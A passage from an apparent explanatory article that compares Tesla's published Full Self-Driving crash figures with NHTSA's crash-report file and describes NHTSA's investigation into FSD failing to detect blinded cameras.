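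Pretensioners are probably the main reason for the gap in 2025. Electrek's totals suggest that Tesla reported about 760 crashes from January to September 2025, around 400 of them with no recorded airbag deployment. Tesla's telematics mostly flag crashes in which a restraint fired, so the pretensioners probably fired in many of the 400, which were reportable for another reason, such as a tow-away. The 570 major collisions implied by Tesla's figures would then fit within the 760.

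Missing reports could also explain the gap. NHTSA began an inquiry into Tesla's late reporting in August 2025, and Tesla said it had fixed the fault. A successful fix would explain the smaller gap in 2026. But the smaller gap could equally come from the 2026 estimate, which depends on an early-year mileage figure that may include driving outside North America. If FSD's rate had worsened to one major collision per 4.5 million miles, Tesla's figures would imply about 1,210 collisions, and the gap would be wide again.

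If the file had far fewer crashes than Tesla's published figures imply, and nothing explained the gap, that would be a reason to ask whether Tesla was reporting everything to NHTSA. It wouldn't show that Tesla's published rate was wrong, since that rate might include the crashes missing from the file. A surplus would be hard to interpret because crashes involving Autopilot could account for the difference. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out missing crashes, because both records depend largely on the same telematics. A crash that destroyed a car's antenna could be missing from both.

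A proper check requires Tesla's monthly count of U.S. FSD crashes in which the Tesla's own airbags deployed. Tesla must have this count, because it has to sort its crashes by mode and severity to calculate its rate. Readers could compare the count with the federal file if Tesla stopped redacting the software version, which would let them remove the Autopilot crashes. The two counts would still differ because of the file's 30-second window, and the difference would help show how many crashes Tesla's five-second rule leaves out.

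### An investigation that began with reports

NHTSA can open an investigation based on crashes reported under the General Order. Its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility began in October 2024 with four such crashes. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it tests whether a suspected defect is serious enough for a recall. According to The Crash Report's *FSD Is Trying to Replace the Safest Drivers in America*, the case by then covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 vehicles.

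The suspected defect is that FSD doesn't always detect when glare, fog or dirt has blinded its cameras. In some of the crashes it gave no warning, or gave one just before impact. NHTSA needs mileage only later, to judge how often the fault occurs, and by then it can order Tesla to supply it.
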